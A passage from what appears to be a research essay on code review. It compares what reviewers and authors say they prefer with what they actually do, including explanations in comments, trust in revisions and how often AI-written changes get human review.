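Stated preferences match behaviour less closely for explanations. Google asks reviewers to explain their comments and researchers recommend more explanation, but reviewers often leave it out and authors often make the requested change anyway. On GitHub, authors acted most on comments that were mainly code, which have less room for prose. An author may want to understand a comment and still take the quickest way to finish the review. If so, a tool trained on the comments that authors act on will learn to supply edits, even if the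 same authors would ask for reasons in a survey.

The labelling experiment with 385 participants and the Munich experiment both suggested that stated trust also predicts individual decisions poorly. The survey and the labelling experiment could both be accurate, because survey respondents were thinking about whole changes, including who would maintain them, while participants in the experiment judged one short revision.

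Surveyed reviewers say they would block a doubtful change, but *Plausible Is Not Enough* also cites studies of software projects in which many changes written by AI agents received no human review. These findings are compatible because respondents described what they do once they have started a review. A team that relies on its reviewers' high standards should first count how many AI-written changes a person actually reads.
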